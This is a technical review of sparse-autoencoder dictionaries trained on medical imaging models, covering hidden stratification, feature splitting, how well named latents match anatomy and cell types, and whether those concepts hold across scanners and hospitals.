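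The team made three cumulative changes to a TopK SAE. They first allowed negative activations, so that one latent can represent two opposite directions. They then added a penalty based on the condition above, and finally an encoder that refines its code over several steps. On synthetic data with 4,096 known, randomly placed features, the three changes together raised the average similarity between runs from 0.61 to 0.999. Allowing negative activations alone raised it to 0.94, which is unsurprising because the synthetic features could also be negative.

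The results on real activations were mixed. In the table, code overlap is the share of latents active in at least one run that were active in both.

| Design | Pythia-160M similarity | Pythia-160M code overlap | DINOv2 similarity | DINOv2 code overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.81 | 40% | 0.84 | 52% |
| Negative activations allowed | 0.87 | 63% | 0.86 | 52% |
| With the added penalty | 0.86 | 53% | 0.85 | 59% |
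| With the multi-step encoder | 0.80 | 38% | 0.81 | 36% |

Allowing negative activations helped most on Pythia, while the penalty improved code overlap only on DINOv2. Both changes slightly increased reconstruction error. The multi-step encoder had the lowest reconstruction error on both models but also the least consistent directions and codes. Nelson and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to the encoder being hard to train. Their guarantee of near-identical dictionaries assumes low error on virtually every input, and real SAEs may also fail to meet its other conditions, such as sufficiently varied combinations of latents.

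## Which concept divisions have been found in diagnostic imaging models?

A diagnostic label often covers patients who need different care. "Lung cancer", for example, includes solid tumours and less dense ones, both in the centre of the lung and near its edge. A model that learns only the broad label can do well on average and still fail on one of these groups. A dictionary that separates the groups could help reveal the failure.

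### One label, two kinds of patient

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) call this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. Their best-known example is pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air leaking into the chest. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray.

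The researchers examined an image classifier trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. Oakden-Rayner, also a radiologist, then labelled the pneumothorax cases in the test set by whether they had a drain, and 80% did. The table gives the AUC, the chance that the model scores a random positive image above a random negative one.

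| Pneumothorax cases | AUC | Share of positive predictions that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | not given |
| With a drain | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 60% |

Patients with a drain are already being treated, while an untreated pneumothorax can be life-threatening. The model therefore did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis, which the overall AUC did not show.

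The theory of hedging suggests how a small dictionary would represent such a label. Suppose the network represents the collapsed lung and the drain as orthogonal directions of equal strength, drains appear only with pneumothorax, and the dictionary has one latent for both. If 80% of pneumothorax cases have drains, the earlier formula gives $\tan 2\varphi = 2(0.8)/0.2 = 8$, so the latent leans 41 degrees from the collapsed-lung direction towards the drain direction. It would fire almost twice as strongly on a pneumothorax with a drain as on one without. This picture is rough because real drains also appear in other patients, but it shows why a second latent would be useful.

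A model can also perform worse on hidden groups when there is no misleading object in the image. A model for hip fractures detected 98.1% of them overall, but only 90.0% of subtle fractures and 91.1% of fractures in the cervical part of the hip. The 90.0% figure is imprecise because the test included only 38 subtle fractures.

Later tests of the drain example found performance gaps of different sizes. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that performance on two public X-ray collections fell when the researchers excluded images with drains. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026), Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues trained linear classifiers on MedCLIP's activations. MedCLIP is a model pretrained on medical images and text. The AUC was 0.840 for images with drains and 0.812 for those without.

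This gap is much smaller than the one from 2019, possibly because of how the team divided the images. They also split the negative images by whether a drain was present, so the presence of a drain could not predict the label within each group. Some drain labels were also wrong. An automatic classifier had labelled the negative images, and it had missed a drain in three of the five images the team inspected.

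### Searching for groups without labels

The 2019 team found the drain problem because a radiologist recognized the pattern. They also clustered the classifier's activations. Among pneumothorax cases, drains appeared in 17% of images in a cluster with a high error rate and 84% in one with a low error rate. On X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands, the same method hardly separated the known groups.

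Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, sorted images into 15 groups using the classifier's predictions and features from a separate pretrained model, but not the true diagnoses. On chest X-rays, the classifier's accuracy was about 90% in most groups but below 60% in some. When the same images were divided by 20 recorded attributes, such as age, sex and other diseases, no group had accuracy this low.

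On photographs of skin lesions, the method found a group of 738 images that the classifier labelled with 5% accuracy. Only 17 of these lesions were malignant, so the classifier had called nearly all the benign ones malignant. The skin groups matched the size and colour of the lesions well. None of the recorded attributes matched the chest groups well, so clinicians would still have to work out what the images in those groups had in common.

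*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out a further limitation of clustering. Training encourages networks to ignore variation irrelevant to the label, so differences in how scanners record an image may not appear in the activations. An SAE trained on those activations has the same limitation. But an SAE can activate several latents for one image, so it could represent the collapsed lung and the drain separately instead of assigning the image to a single group.

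### A dictionary for chest X-rays

Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues (2024), in *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features*, trained an SAE to help write radiology reports. They used activations from 239,931 chest X-rays in Rad-DINO, a radiology image model that summarizes each X-ray in one vector. The SAE's dictionary had 49,152 latents, 64 times as many as the numbers in the vector.

For each latent, they collected the radiologists' reports on the images that activated it most strongly, and had a language model describe what the reports shared. To write a report on a new image, a language model combined the descriptions of its active latents. Their examples include latents for a spine curved to the right, cloudy areas in both lungs, fluid around one lung and a pacemaker. The dictionary had latents for medical devices as well as diseases, and some latents specified whether a finding was on one side or both.

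The team checked two of the descriptions by training an image generator to produce X-rays from the Rad-DINO vectors. Raising or lowering the latent for a pacemaker added or removed a pacemaker in the generated image, and the latent for an enlarged heart worked the same way. This supports the descriptions better than a list of matching images does, but it covers only two of tens of thousands of latents.

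### CT and MRI scans of normal anatomy

Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, looked for anatomical concepts throughout the body. They used 909,873 slices from 1,844 CT and MRI scans, and two foundation models: BiomedParse, designed for biomedical images, and DINOv3, a general vision model. They trained Matryoshka SAEs, in which each smaller nested dictionary must reconstruct the activations on its own. The versions they selected had dictionaries of 128, 512, 2,048 and 8,192 latents.

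The levels ran from coarse to fine. A typical latent in the innermost dictionary fired on about 40,000 images for BiomedParse and 17,000 for DINOv3. A typical latent that only the largest dictionary added fired on 1,200 images for BiomedParse and 152 for DINOv3.

The team tested whether latents corresponded to anatomy by listing which of 121 organs appeared in the ten images that activated each latent most strongly. They measured the overlap between two images as the number of organs in both divided by the number in either. An image with the liver, stomach and spleen and another with the liver, spleen and left kidney have an overlap of 2/4, or 0.5. A latent counted as coherent if the average overlap among its ten images was higher than for random images.

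Most coherent latents were in the deepest level, which Wesp and colleagues interpret as a concentration of organ-specific concepts there. However, the deepest level also contains three-quarters of the dictionary, and a smaller share of its latents were coherent:

| Level | Latents available | Coherent, BiomedParse | Coherent, DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three together | 2,048 | 1,072 (52%) | 1,216 (59%) |
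| Deepest | 6,144 | 2,610 (42%) | 2,361 (38%) |

Latents that never fired may account for some of this difference. A latent can also be coherent without being specific to one organ. One that fires on any slice through the upper abdomen would easily count as coherent, because those slices show much the same organs.

The study therefore also scores specificity as $1 - H/\ln 121$, where $H$ is the entropy of the organ counts in the ten images. A latent whose images show only one organ scores 1. If every image shows the same 20 organs, the latent scores 0.38, even if it consistently responds to one of them. This measure may undervalue latents for organs in crowded parts of the body.

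The study used a copy of BiomedParse with random weights as a control. SAEs explained between 59% and 92% of the variance in the random network's activations, compared with 89% to 94% for the trained BiomedParse. But the latents from the random network identified anatomy poorly, with an AUC of at most 0.65, while the best SAEs on the trained models reached about 0.82 and 0.85. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary contains medical concepts.

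The comparison with the random network was less decisive for the combined score of coherence and specificity. Across SAE settings, DINOv3 scored 0.36 to 0.71 and the random network scored 0.04 to 0.20, but BiomedParse scored 0.04 to 0.39, which overlaps with the random network's range. Wesp and colleagues give the level-by-level results only for the trained models. Matryoshka training itself favours broad latents in the inner dictionaries, so the coarse-to-fine order does not show that the networks contain such a hierarchy.

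The two models also seemed to divide the abdomen differently. In a search for abdominal CT scans of an elderly patient, DINOv3 had three latents specific to abdominal CT. BiomedParse had only latents that mixed CT with MRI, and its search returned chest images. This was a single search, so it only illustrates the difference.

This study includes only scans without disease, so it can provide evidence that dictionaries separate organs, body regions and types of scan, but not that they separate one kind of tumour or fracture from another.

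### Cells in tissue slides

Pathologists diagnose many diseases from thin slices of stained tissue. In early work on images of such tissue, Le and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on a pathology foundation model. According to Vilars, Trinh and colleagues (2026), some of the latents tracked the numbers of cells in an image, and a model trained on everyday photographs had no such latents.

*A Gene Informed Benchmark for BioScoring of Pathology Foundation Models*, by Vilars and colleagues, introduced a larger test called BioScore. It used 27 tissue sections from 13 organs, on which a laboratory method had recorded which genes were active at each position. Because some combinations of genes mark specific cells, the team could map 52 cell identities without anyone labeling the images. They divided the sections into 112,056 small patches and compared these maps with the places where SAE latents fired.

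Larger models have larger dictionaries and so more chances of a lucky match. To make the comparison fair, the team clustered every model's latents into 3,000 groups by decoder direction. For each cell identity $s$, they then chose the group $g$ with the highest score

$$Q(g,s) = \rho(g,s) - 3\,U(g,s)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the group's activity and the identity's map, and $U$ is a penalty for also following other identities. Some overlap is unavoidable because different cells often occur together. If a group has a correlation of 0.6 with plasma cells, and plasma cells have a correlation of 0.5 with B cells, the group should have a correlation of about 0.3 with B cells. Only a correlation above 0.3 adds to the penalty.

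Without the penalty, the 52 identities matched only 34 to 43 different groups, because some groups followed several kinds of cell that occur together. With the penalty, they matched 46 to 51.

The eight pathology models scored between 0.299 and 0.371, and the three general vision models between 0.214 and 0.232. Differences between SAE seeds were much smaller than the gap between the two kinds of model. The gap was widest for the hormone-producing cells of the pancreas, where the average correlation was 0.57 for pathology models and 0.09 for general vision models. No model had a good match for mast cells or for certain other immune cells. Vilars and colleagues suggest these cells may be too small and scattered to stand out in a patch.

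Even for the pathology models, single groups captured only part of the available information. On the 27 identities that the team could test with both methods, a supervised classifier matched the maps more closely than the best SAE group did for every model. One possible reason is that the dictionary spreads an identity over several groups, though the team did not test this.

### What happens when the dictionary gets wider?

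*Med-SegLens* provides the most direct evidence of splitting in an imaging model. It compared sparse autoencoders with three dictionary widths and found that broad latents gave way to fragmented ones as the width increased. The autoencoders were trained on activations from a middle layer of SegFormer, a network used to outline tumours in scans of adults with glioma, a type of brain tumour. The researchers found the broad latents harder to interpret and chose the middle width, 16 times that of the activations, as the best compromise.

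The published measurements cover reconstruction error, explained variance and the share of unused latents. None measures splitting, for example by counting how many latents in the widest dictionary replaced a single latent in the narrowest. The account of broad and fragmented latents therefore depends on the researchers' own inspection.

At the chosen width, each tumour class had several latents, which differed by the tumour's side, size, shape and depth in the brain. Some of these distinctions may be clinically useful. But size and depth vary continuously, so the dictionary could be dividing them at arbitrary points, as it can with a circle. Retraining the SAE and checking whether the boundaries moved would help to show whether they are arbitrary.

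The researchers also applied the method to photographs of faces and found separate latents for eyes with and without glasses. A similar division between pneumothorax with and without a drain would be useful, but this result comes from ordinary photographs.

The network's design affected the divisions too. SegFormer and U-Net, an older design, were trained on the same data, but in 100 adult cases, tumour-related latents made up 28.8% of the activity in SegFormer and 2.8% in U-Net. Most of U-Net's activity was in latents for the background.

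Two of the other studies also tried several widths, and neither found clear evidence of fragmentation:

| Study | Width relative to activations | What the score measures | Score, narrowest to widest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdulaal and colleagues, sparser SAEs | 32, 64, 128 | Accuracy of generated reports | 29.5, 33.8, 32.2 |
| Abdulaal and colleagues, denser SAEs | 32, 64, 128 | Accuracy of generated reports | 30.2, 29.7, 29.6 |
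| Vilars and colleagues, without grouping | 4, 8, 16 | Match to cell identities | 0.309, 0.319, 0.322 |

Abdulaal and colleagues suggest that the narrowest dictionary was too coarse and the widest too fine to describe from the reports available. This explanation fits the sparser SAEs, where a dictionary of intermediate width scored highest, but that peak disappears when more latents can fire. The score also depends on the language models that describe the latents and write the reports, so it measures the dictionary only indirectly.

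The steady BioScore results do not rule out splitting either. At each width, the test picks the latent that best matches each cell identity, so the score could stay the same if a general latent split and one of the pieces, or a new latent, matched equally well.

Some medical researchers already design SAEs to limit feature splitting. *Glyph* (2026), which applies SAEs to scans, reports and laboratory results, uses nested dictionaries because ordinary TopK SAEs tend to miss the broader clinical concepts.

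### What can the names miss?

Judging whether a dictionary has separated two concepts also requires naming its latents correctly. Most of these studies begin with the images that activate a latent most strongly. In the pneumothorax data, a latent that responded only to the collapsed lung would have a drain in about eight of its ten strongest images, if it fired equally strongly in patients with and without a drain. A latent that responded only to the drain could have a very similar set. Telling the two latents apart would require images of patients with only a collapsed lung or only a drain.

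Written reports are another source of error because radiologists often leave out findings that do not matter for the patient's care. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe shoulder, arm and hand X-rays whose original labels marked only 60% of degenerative joint disease cases as abnormal. A language model cannot extract findings that a report omits.

Organ labels and tumour outlines are more consistent, but they cover only what someone has chosen to label. The organ lists used by Wesp and colleagues record which organs are present in a slice, but not what caused a latent to fire. *Med-SegLens* compares where a latent is active with outlines of the tumour and the brain. This can match a latent to the swelling around a tumour, but it would not show whether the latent responds to the swelling or to a particular scanner's noise in the same area.

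Using gene activity as the reference avoids human labels, but it does not cover every cell type. Vilars and colleagues could not test for fibroblasts or liver cells because the laboratory panels lacked those cells' main marker genes. A pathologist checked that the reference cell maps made sense on the tissue, but this did not test the latents.

Wesp and colleagues used one copy of MedGemma, Google's medical language model, to describe each latent from five of its images and their recorded details. They then gave a second copy the images and asked it to pick the best of five descriptions. It chose the right one for 70 of 100 BiomedParse latents and 83 of 100 DINOv3 latents, compared with 20 of 100 expected by chance.

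These results are encouraging but probably too favourable. The team tested only the 100 latents with the highest scores for coherence and specificity, and took the wrong descriptions at random from other latents. A description such as "CT of the chest" could easily be chosen over four that mention other parts of the body. It might not be chosen over a description of a neighbouring split, such as "CT of the upper chest", which is the comparison that matters for feature splitting. The two copies of MedGemma may also make the same mistakes, and no radiologist checked the descriptions.

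Pathologists can make finer distinctions, and projects such as *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (2026) depend on named tissue features that pathologists would recognize. But experts have time to review only a small part of a dictionary. In PICASSO, another recent project that Vilars and colleagues describe, pathologists interpreted only selected latents from a pathology model, so it is unclear how many of the others make sense.

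Experts also disagree most where the divisions are finest. In *Class visualizations and activation atlases for computational pathology*, four pathologists annotated tissue images and pictures generated to show what a foundation model had learned. Broad groups of tissues and cancers formed coherent regions in the model's activations, but finer categories overlapped more, and the generated pictures became more ambiguous as the experts' disagreement grew. A narrow latent may be hard to name because of the dictionary, the network or a distinction that pathologists disagree on.

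## Do imaging concepts found at one hospital hold at another?

A name that pathologists at one hospital give a latent may not fit at another hospital with a different scanner, stains or patients, even if both use the same network and dictionary. Checking the name requires separate tests of whether the latent still fires, whether it still marks the same tissue, and whether the model's prediction still depends on it.

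A latent can pass one of these tests and fail another. Cribriform glands, which have several holes like a sieve, are a warning sign in prostate cancer. Suppose a latent fires when an activation's component along a "cribriform" direction exceeds 0.5, and this component is 1 on cribriform glands and 0 on other tissue. If a new scanner lowers the component by 0.6 everywhere, the latent never fires. If the scanner instead raises it by 0.6, the latent fires on all tissue, at 1.6 on cribriform glands and 0.6 elsewhere. Its AUC is still perfect because AUC depends only on ranking. Even a latent that marks exactly the right glands may not affect the diagnosis if later layers use other information.

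### How strongly do activations reflect the hospital?

Pathology foundation models encode a lot about where an image came from. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), de Jong and colleagues tested ten of these models and could predict an image's medical centre from nine of them with 93% to 99% accuracy.

This would do little harm if the differences between hospitals were small compared with the differences between tissues. The robustness index compares the two by looking at each image's nearest neighbours in activation space:

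$$\text{RI} = \frac{SO}{SO + OS}$$

Here $SO$ counts neighbours from another centre with the same tissue class, and $OS$ counts neighbours from the same centre with a different tissue class. The index is 1 when $OS$ is zero and 0.5 when the two counts are equal.

*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) measures the index for ten models on three image collections. The table shows four of the models, including UNI2-h and H0-mini, which are used in the two dictionary studies below.

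| Model | TCGA | Camelyon | Tolkach | Average | Average after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| H0-mini | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| UNI2-h | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.81 |

The index depends heavily on the image collection. Camelyon contains lymph-node images, with and without cancer, from five Dutch centres. On these images, about 98 of every 100 neighbours counted for Phikon-v2 came from the same centre but had the wrong tissue class. Three of the centres use the same scanner model, and their images formed a single cluster in a plot of Phikon-v2's activations. Images from the other two centres, which use Hamamatsu and Philips scanners, formed a separate cluster for each centre. Much of the apparent difference between hospitals may therefore come from their scanners.

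Scanning the same tissue on different scanners separates the effect of the scanner from differences between patients. Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, used 323 lung-cancer specimens, each digitized on six scanners. They trained classifiers on five foundation models to predict a mutation in the EGFR gene, then measured how much the raw score for one specimen varied between scanners. On a held-out set of 224 specimens, the standard deviation was between 32% and 45% of the average score, depending on the model. These percentages may exaggerate the problem, because even a small variation looks large when the raw score is near zero, where the classifier is undecided. A two-dimensional plot of a model's activations can miss this sensitivity to the scanner. The activations of UNI, one of the five models, did not seem to group by scanner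 in such a plot, but its predictions varied by 40%.

Sensitivity to the hospital does the most harm when the hospital also predicts the label. If most of the cancer slides in a training set come from one hospital, a classifier can learn to recognize the hospital instead of the cancer. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) reports that, across models and datasets, the accuracy of slide classifiers fell steadily as the correlation between hospital and label increased. How much it fell depended partly on how the classifier combined patches into a slide-level prediction.

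Developers can reduce the sensitivity by fine-tuning the foundation model. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes training a model to give the same tissue similar activations under different stains and scanners. This raised UNI2-h's average index from 0.76 to 0.91, the same improvement that Filiot and colleagues report for their method. The agreement is encouraging, but both results have limitations. Filiot and colleagues, who work at a company, have not published their training method, and the other team used the robustness benchmark to choose which version of each model to keep.

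A second test of the published method used scanners and stains that were absent from training. Given one tile of tissue, UNI2-h had to find the same location among 256 candidates from another scan. The method raised its success rate from 94% to almost 100% across scanners and from 76% to 91% across stains. The tissue locations did appear in training, so the test did not cover new tissue.

### Following named gland patterns across five datasets

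None of these measurements tracks an individual concept. The fullest attempt to do so is *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, in which Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis used an SAE to grade prostate cancer. Pathologists grade this cancer by the shape of its glands. They assign each region a Gleason pattern from 3 to 5, and these patterns determine an overall Grade Group from 1 to 5.

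The researchers trained a Matryoshka BatchTopK SAE with 2,048 latents on activations from UNI2-h, which they left unchanged. The activations came from 4,048 biopsy slides from one centre, part of the PANDA-Radboud collection. Each activation has 1,536 numbers and represents a square of tissue about 32 micrometres wide. On average, 48 latents fire on each square.

They then aligned the dictionary with expert labels. Groups of three pathologists had outlined nine gland shapes on small tissue cores from a second dataset, GleasonXAI. The researchers trained the SAE further on 812 of these cores. They trained it jointly with a small linear layer for each shape, which predicted the fraction of pathologists who had marked that shape. A penalty kept the number of latents per shape low. Three shapes had too few labels for reliable results. Leaving them out left six shapes with 69 latents, some of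 which belong to more than one shape.

The labels therefore helped to shape the aligned latents, so the SAE did not find these concepts on its own. Using labels this way is sensible for building a grading tool, but it makes the study weaker evidence about whether unsupervised latents carry over between hospitals.

The researchers map each shape by scaling the activations of its latents and adding them up at each square. A separate grading network predicts the Gleason patterns from all 2,048 latents. The researchers used the remaining three datasets only for testing. Gleason2019 contains more tissue cores, SICAPv2 has biopsy images from another hospital, and PAR has 339 biopsies, each scanned on three machines.

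#### Do the latents still fire?

Across all the datasets, an average of 47 to 52 latents fired on each square. The SAE uses a fixed threshold after training, so nothing forces this number to stay near 48. But it could also stay the same if different latents were firing, so the share of activation that belongs to the 69 named latents is more informative. On squares that the grading network called tumour, the median share was between 0.38 and 0.45 on every dataset except for one of the three PAR scanners:

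| PAR scanner | Active latents | Reconstruction error | Named share of activation | Agreement with pathologist 1 | Agreement with pathologist 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leica | 46.7 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Grundium | 50.8 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Hamamatsu | 48.7 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.63 |

The agreement columns compare Grade Groups using weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The kappa between the two pathologists was 0.81.

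All three machines scanned the same biopsies, so a difference in patients cannot explain the drop on the Hamamatsu scans. The system placed one biopsy in Grade Group 5 on the Leica and Grundium scans, as all three pathologists did, but in Grade Group 4 on the Hamamatsu scan. The comparison may slightly understate the drop, because it leaves out 16 slides whose Hamamatsu scans broke into fragments too small to score.

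A grading network that read UNI2-h's activations directly also got worse on the Hamamatsu scans, and in more of the comparisons than the network that used the SAE. Zafeiriou and colleagues conclude that the problem probably arises before the SAE. This seems right, because a fixed dictionary cannot restore what is missing if the foundation model represents tumour differently on these scans.

The reconstruction error gave no warning, and was in fact lowest on the Hamamatsu scans. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, provide a theory that helps to explain what this error can detect. They summarize a set of activations by the $r$ directions along which they are largest. Write $\Pi_{\text{new}}$ for the projection onto these directions in the new data, $\Pi_{\text{dict}}$ for the projection onto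 the dictionary's own $r$ main directions, and $\Delta = \|\Pi_{\text{new}} - \Pi_{\text{dict}}\|_F$ for the distance between the two. The avoidable error on the new data then satisfies

$$\frac{\lambda_r - \lambda_{r+1}}{2}\,\Delta^2 \;\le\; \text{avoidable error} \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_1 - \lambda_n}{2}\,\Delta^2$$

where $\lambda_1 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_n$ are the mean squared sizes of the new activations along their principal directions.

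For example, suppose activations have two dimensions, with a mean square of 4 along one axis and 1 along the other, and the dictionary covers only the larger axis. Its mean squared error is 1. If both axes are rotated by 30 degrees in the new images, $\Delta^2$ is 0.5 and both bounds on the avoidable error equal 0.75, so the dictionary's mean squared error rises to 1.75.

Reconstruction error rises when activations move out of the space that the dictionary describes well. It would not rise if the activations of tumour tissue moved towards those of other tissue within that space, even though different latents would fire. Such a shift would fit the Hamamatsu results, but nobody has tested this explanation.

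Lim, Kim and colleagues also propose a repair, which rotates the decoder directions to fit the new activations and then adjusts them. In their tests on language models, this worked at least as well as retraining the dictionary on the new data. But the repair does not change the encoder, so every latent fires on the same inputs as before. It could improve the reconstruction of images from a new scanner, but could not fix a latent that has stopped firing or fires on the wrong tissue.

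#### Do they mark the same tissue?

SICAPv2, the dataset from the external hospital, labels cribriform glands, and neither the SAE nor the alignment had used those labels. The researchers scored each image patch by the share of it that their map marked as cribriform. The AUC was 0.849, with a 95% interval from 0.723 to 0.984. The interval is wide because the 2,122 test patches come from only 31 slides and 21 patients.

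Part of this result may reflect the easier task of distinguishing pattern 4 cancer, which includes cribriform glands, from everything else. On pattern 4 patches alone, the AUC was 0.789 (interval 0.629 to 0.963). A neural network trained on the same expert labels without an SAE scored 0.822 on all patches and 0.746 on pattern 4 patches. The named latents therefore seem to carry over about as well as an ordinary supervised detector, although the test is too small to rank the two.

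The result is good evidence that the cribriform latents still respond more to cribriform glands than to other tissue. But as in the example with the raised component, a good AUC does not show that a cut-off chosen at the first hospital would work at the second. The result also covers only one of the six shapes, because SICAPv2 does not label the others.

For pattern 5, the researchers combined the maps for cords of cells, solid groups and comedonecrosis (dead tissue inside tumour glands). On 101 Gleason2019 cores not used in training, the combined map had an AUC between 0.846 and 0.919, depending on which of six pathologists provided the reference. This is a test on new tissue more than on a new hospital, because GleasonXAI includes another 143 cores from the same collection.

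PAR would be the best dataset for checking whether a latent marks the same glands on different scanners, because the tissue is identical. But it has only whole-slide grades and no outlines of gland shapes, so it is unknown which of the six maps, if any, changed on the Hamamatsu scans.

#### Does the grade still depend on them?

To test whether the grading network depended on the named latents for a pattern, the researchers set those latents to zero and counted how many squares the network still assigned to that pattern. As a control, they removed 20 random sets of unnamed latents, each with as many latents as the named set and firing about as often.

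| Pattern | Named latents removed | Change in predictions of this pattern | Change with random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | −98% | −10% to +11% |
| 4 | 34 | −54% | −8% to +12% |
| 5 | 20 | −88% | −15% to +31% |

These figures come from 100 test slides. The grading network relies on the named latents, most of all for patterns 3 and 5. Removing them left about half of the pattern 4 predictions in place, so unnamed latents also supply evidence for that pattern. Across the full test set, removing only the cribriform latents eliminated about a third of the pattern 4 predictions.

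All the slides in this test come from PANDA-Radboud, the collection the researchers used to train the SAE and the grading network. They report no removal results for the external hospital or the three PAR scanners. Repeating the test on those slides would need no new expert labels, because it only counts predictions before and after the removal.

Another comparison by Zafeiriou and colleagues gives indirect evidence. They trained two grading networks of the same design, one on the SAE's latents and one on the original activations. The activation network outlined the tissue slightly better on PANDA-Radboud, but the latent network did better on patterns 4 and 5 at the external hospital. The latents as a whole therefore seem to support grading that carries over well, but this could be due to the 1,979 unnamed latents as much as the 69 named ones.

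### What seven repeated runs can establish

Zafeiriou and colleagues knew that dictionaries trained from different seeds often contain different latents, so they repeated the procedure seven times. Four runs started from the same SAE and repeated only the alignment, while the other three started from newly trained SAEs. The table gives the AUC of each map on GleasonXAI cores labelled only by pathologists who had not labelled any of the data for that alignment.

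| Gland shape | Named latents | AUC, main run | AUC, range over seven runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-formed glands | 16 | 0.921 | 0.919–0.924 |
| Cribriform glands | 24 | 0.899 | 0.898–0.900 |
| Poorly formed and fused glands | 17 | 0.759 | 0.759–0.763 |
| Cords | 15 | 0.949 | 0.947–0.950 |
| Solid groups | 12 | 0.943 | 0.938–0.946 |
| Comedonecrosis | 5 | 0.719 | 0.719–0.860 |

Five of the maps varied by less than 0.01. Comedonecrosis varied by 0.14, and its best run was above the main run's 95% interval of 0.617 to 0.812. It had the fewest latents, with five, and only one of them responded more specifically to comedonecrosis than to any other shape. A rare finding with few labelled examples may therefore be much less stable than the average result suggests.

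The five stable maps do not show that the same latents returned, because every run adjusted its SAE to predict the same kind of expert labels and the score applies to the sum of a group of latents. One run could represent cribriform glands with 24 latents that each cover a different size of gland, while another could divide them by the number of holes, and both sums could have an AUC of 0.90. Even the maps could differ, because two maps with the same AUC can make their mistakes on different glands.

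Zafeiriou and colleagues conclude that the named shapes do not depend on one particular dictionary. That is reasonable for the five stable maps, though only three of the seven runs used a new SAE. They would need to match latents between runs by when they fire to find out whether individual latents are equally stable. They scored the repeated runs only on GleasonXAI, so it is not known how much the result at the external hospital would vary. Every run used the same copy of UNI2-h, so the study does not test what happens when developers retrain the foundation model.

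### Finding and removing the latents that respond to the scanner

If some latents change with the scanner, removing them might help. Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) tried this in *EXPOSE* on prostate tissue from patients who had their prostates removed between 1992 and 2014. They wanted to predict whether the cancer would return within five years.

They trained an SAE with 3,840 latents and an L1 penalty on activations from H0-mini. Its training data included 8,141 tissue cores, each scanned on both an Aperio and a 3DHistech machine. They then trained a linear classifier to predict from the latents which scanner was used. Because activations cannot be negative, latents with large positive weights indicate the 3DHistech scanner, and those with large negative weights indicate the Aperio. They ranked the latents from the most positive weight down, set the first $k$ to zero, and trained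 another linear classifier to predict relapse from the rest, using only Aperio scans.

The strongest scanner latents often responded to similar or identical tissue on both machines but with different strengths, and some also fired on the empty background. The latents that mattered most for relapse tended to have small weights in the scanner classifier, so scanner and disease information seem to be partly separate in this dictionary.

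The effect on prediction was small. The table shows the AUC for relapse, averaged over five seeds. The four sets listed below the two scanners were not used in training.

| Test images | Original activations | All latents | 256 latents removed | 3,500 latents removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aperio scanner | 0.682 | 0.692 | 0.694 | 0.692 |
| 3DHistech scanner | 0.686 | 0.694 | 0.698 | 0.691 |
| Another region of the prostate | 0.654 | 0.655 | 0.658 | 0.677 |
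| Thinner slices | 0.605 | 0.578 | 0.578 | 0.586 |
| Thicker slices | 0.582 | 0.584 | 0.584 | 0.596 |
| Longer staining | 0.617 | 0.618 | 0.620 | 0.627 |
| Average of the four unseen sets | 0.614 | 0.609 | 0.610 | 0.622 |

Removing 256 latents raised the AUC by less than 0.004 on each of the two scanners. The average AUC on the unseen sets was highest with 3,500 latents removed, but only 0.008 higher than with the original activations. On thinner slices, the original activations did better than any version of the SAE.

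All four unseen sets were scanned on the same Aperio scanner model as the training images, so results on them reflect changes in the tissue and its preparation, not a new scanner. This makes it doubtful that the improvement on these sets came from removing information about the scanner, as Witte and colleagues suggest. The largest gain, from 0.654 to 0.677, came on tissue from another region of the prostate, where the scanner, slice thickness and staining were all unchanged.

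Removing 3,500 of the 3,840 latents also leaves only 340, which should be the ones that most strongly indicate the Aperio scanner, given how the researchers ranked them. A simpler explanation for the gain is that a classifier with 340 inputs overfits less than one with 3,840. Removing 3,500 latents at random would test this, but the researchers report random removal only for a measure of how images cluster, not for relapse prediction.

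The clustering measure supports a narrower claim, that the ranking identifies latents that carry information about how an image was made. The measure compares how often an image's 20 nearest neighbours share its relapse label with how often they come from the same set, after correcting both for chance. Removing latents with high scanner weights steadily improved this balance, while removing the same number at random had little effect until about 1,000 were gone. Removing them has not yet been shown to make relapse predictions much more reliable, and since all the tissue came from one dataset, the study does not test transfer to another hospital.

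### CT scans, mammograms and retinal photographs

Outside pathology, studies usually measure whether a model's accuracy holds at a new site, and few test whether its concepts do. *Glyph* is the main exception in radiology. Its developers trained separate SAEs on abdominal CT scans, written reports and laboratory results, then applied them unchanged to three other patient groups. The CT SAE had 343 latents.

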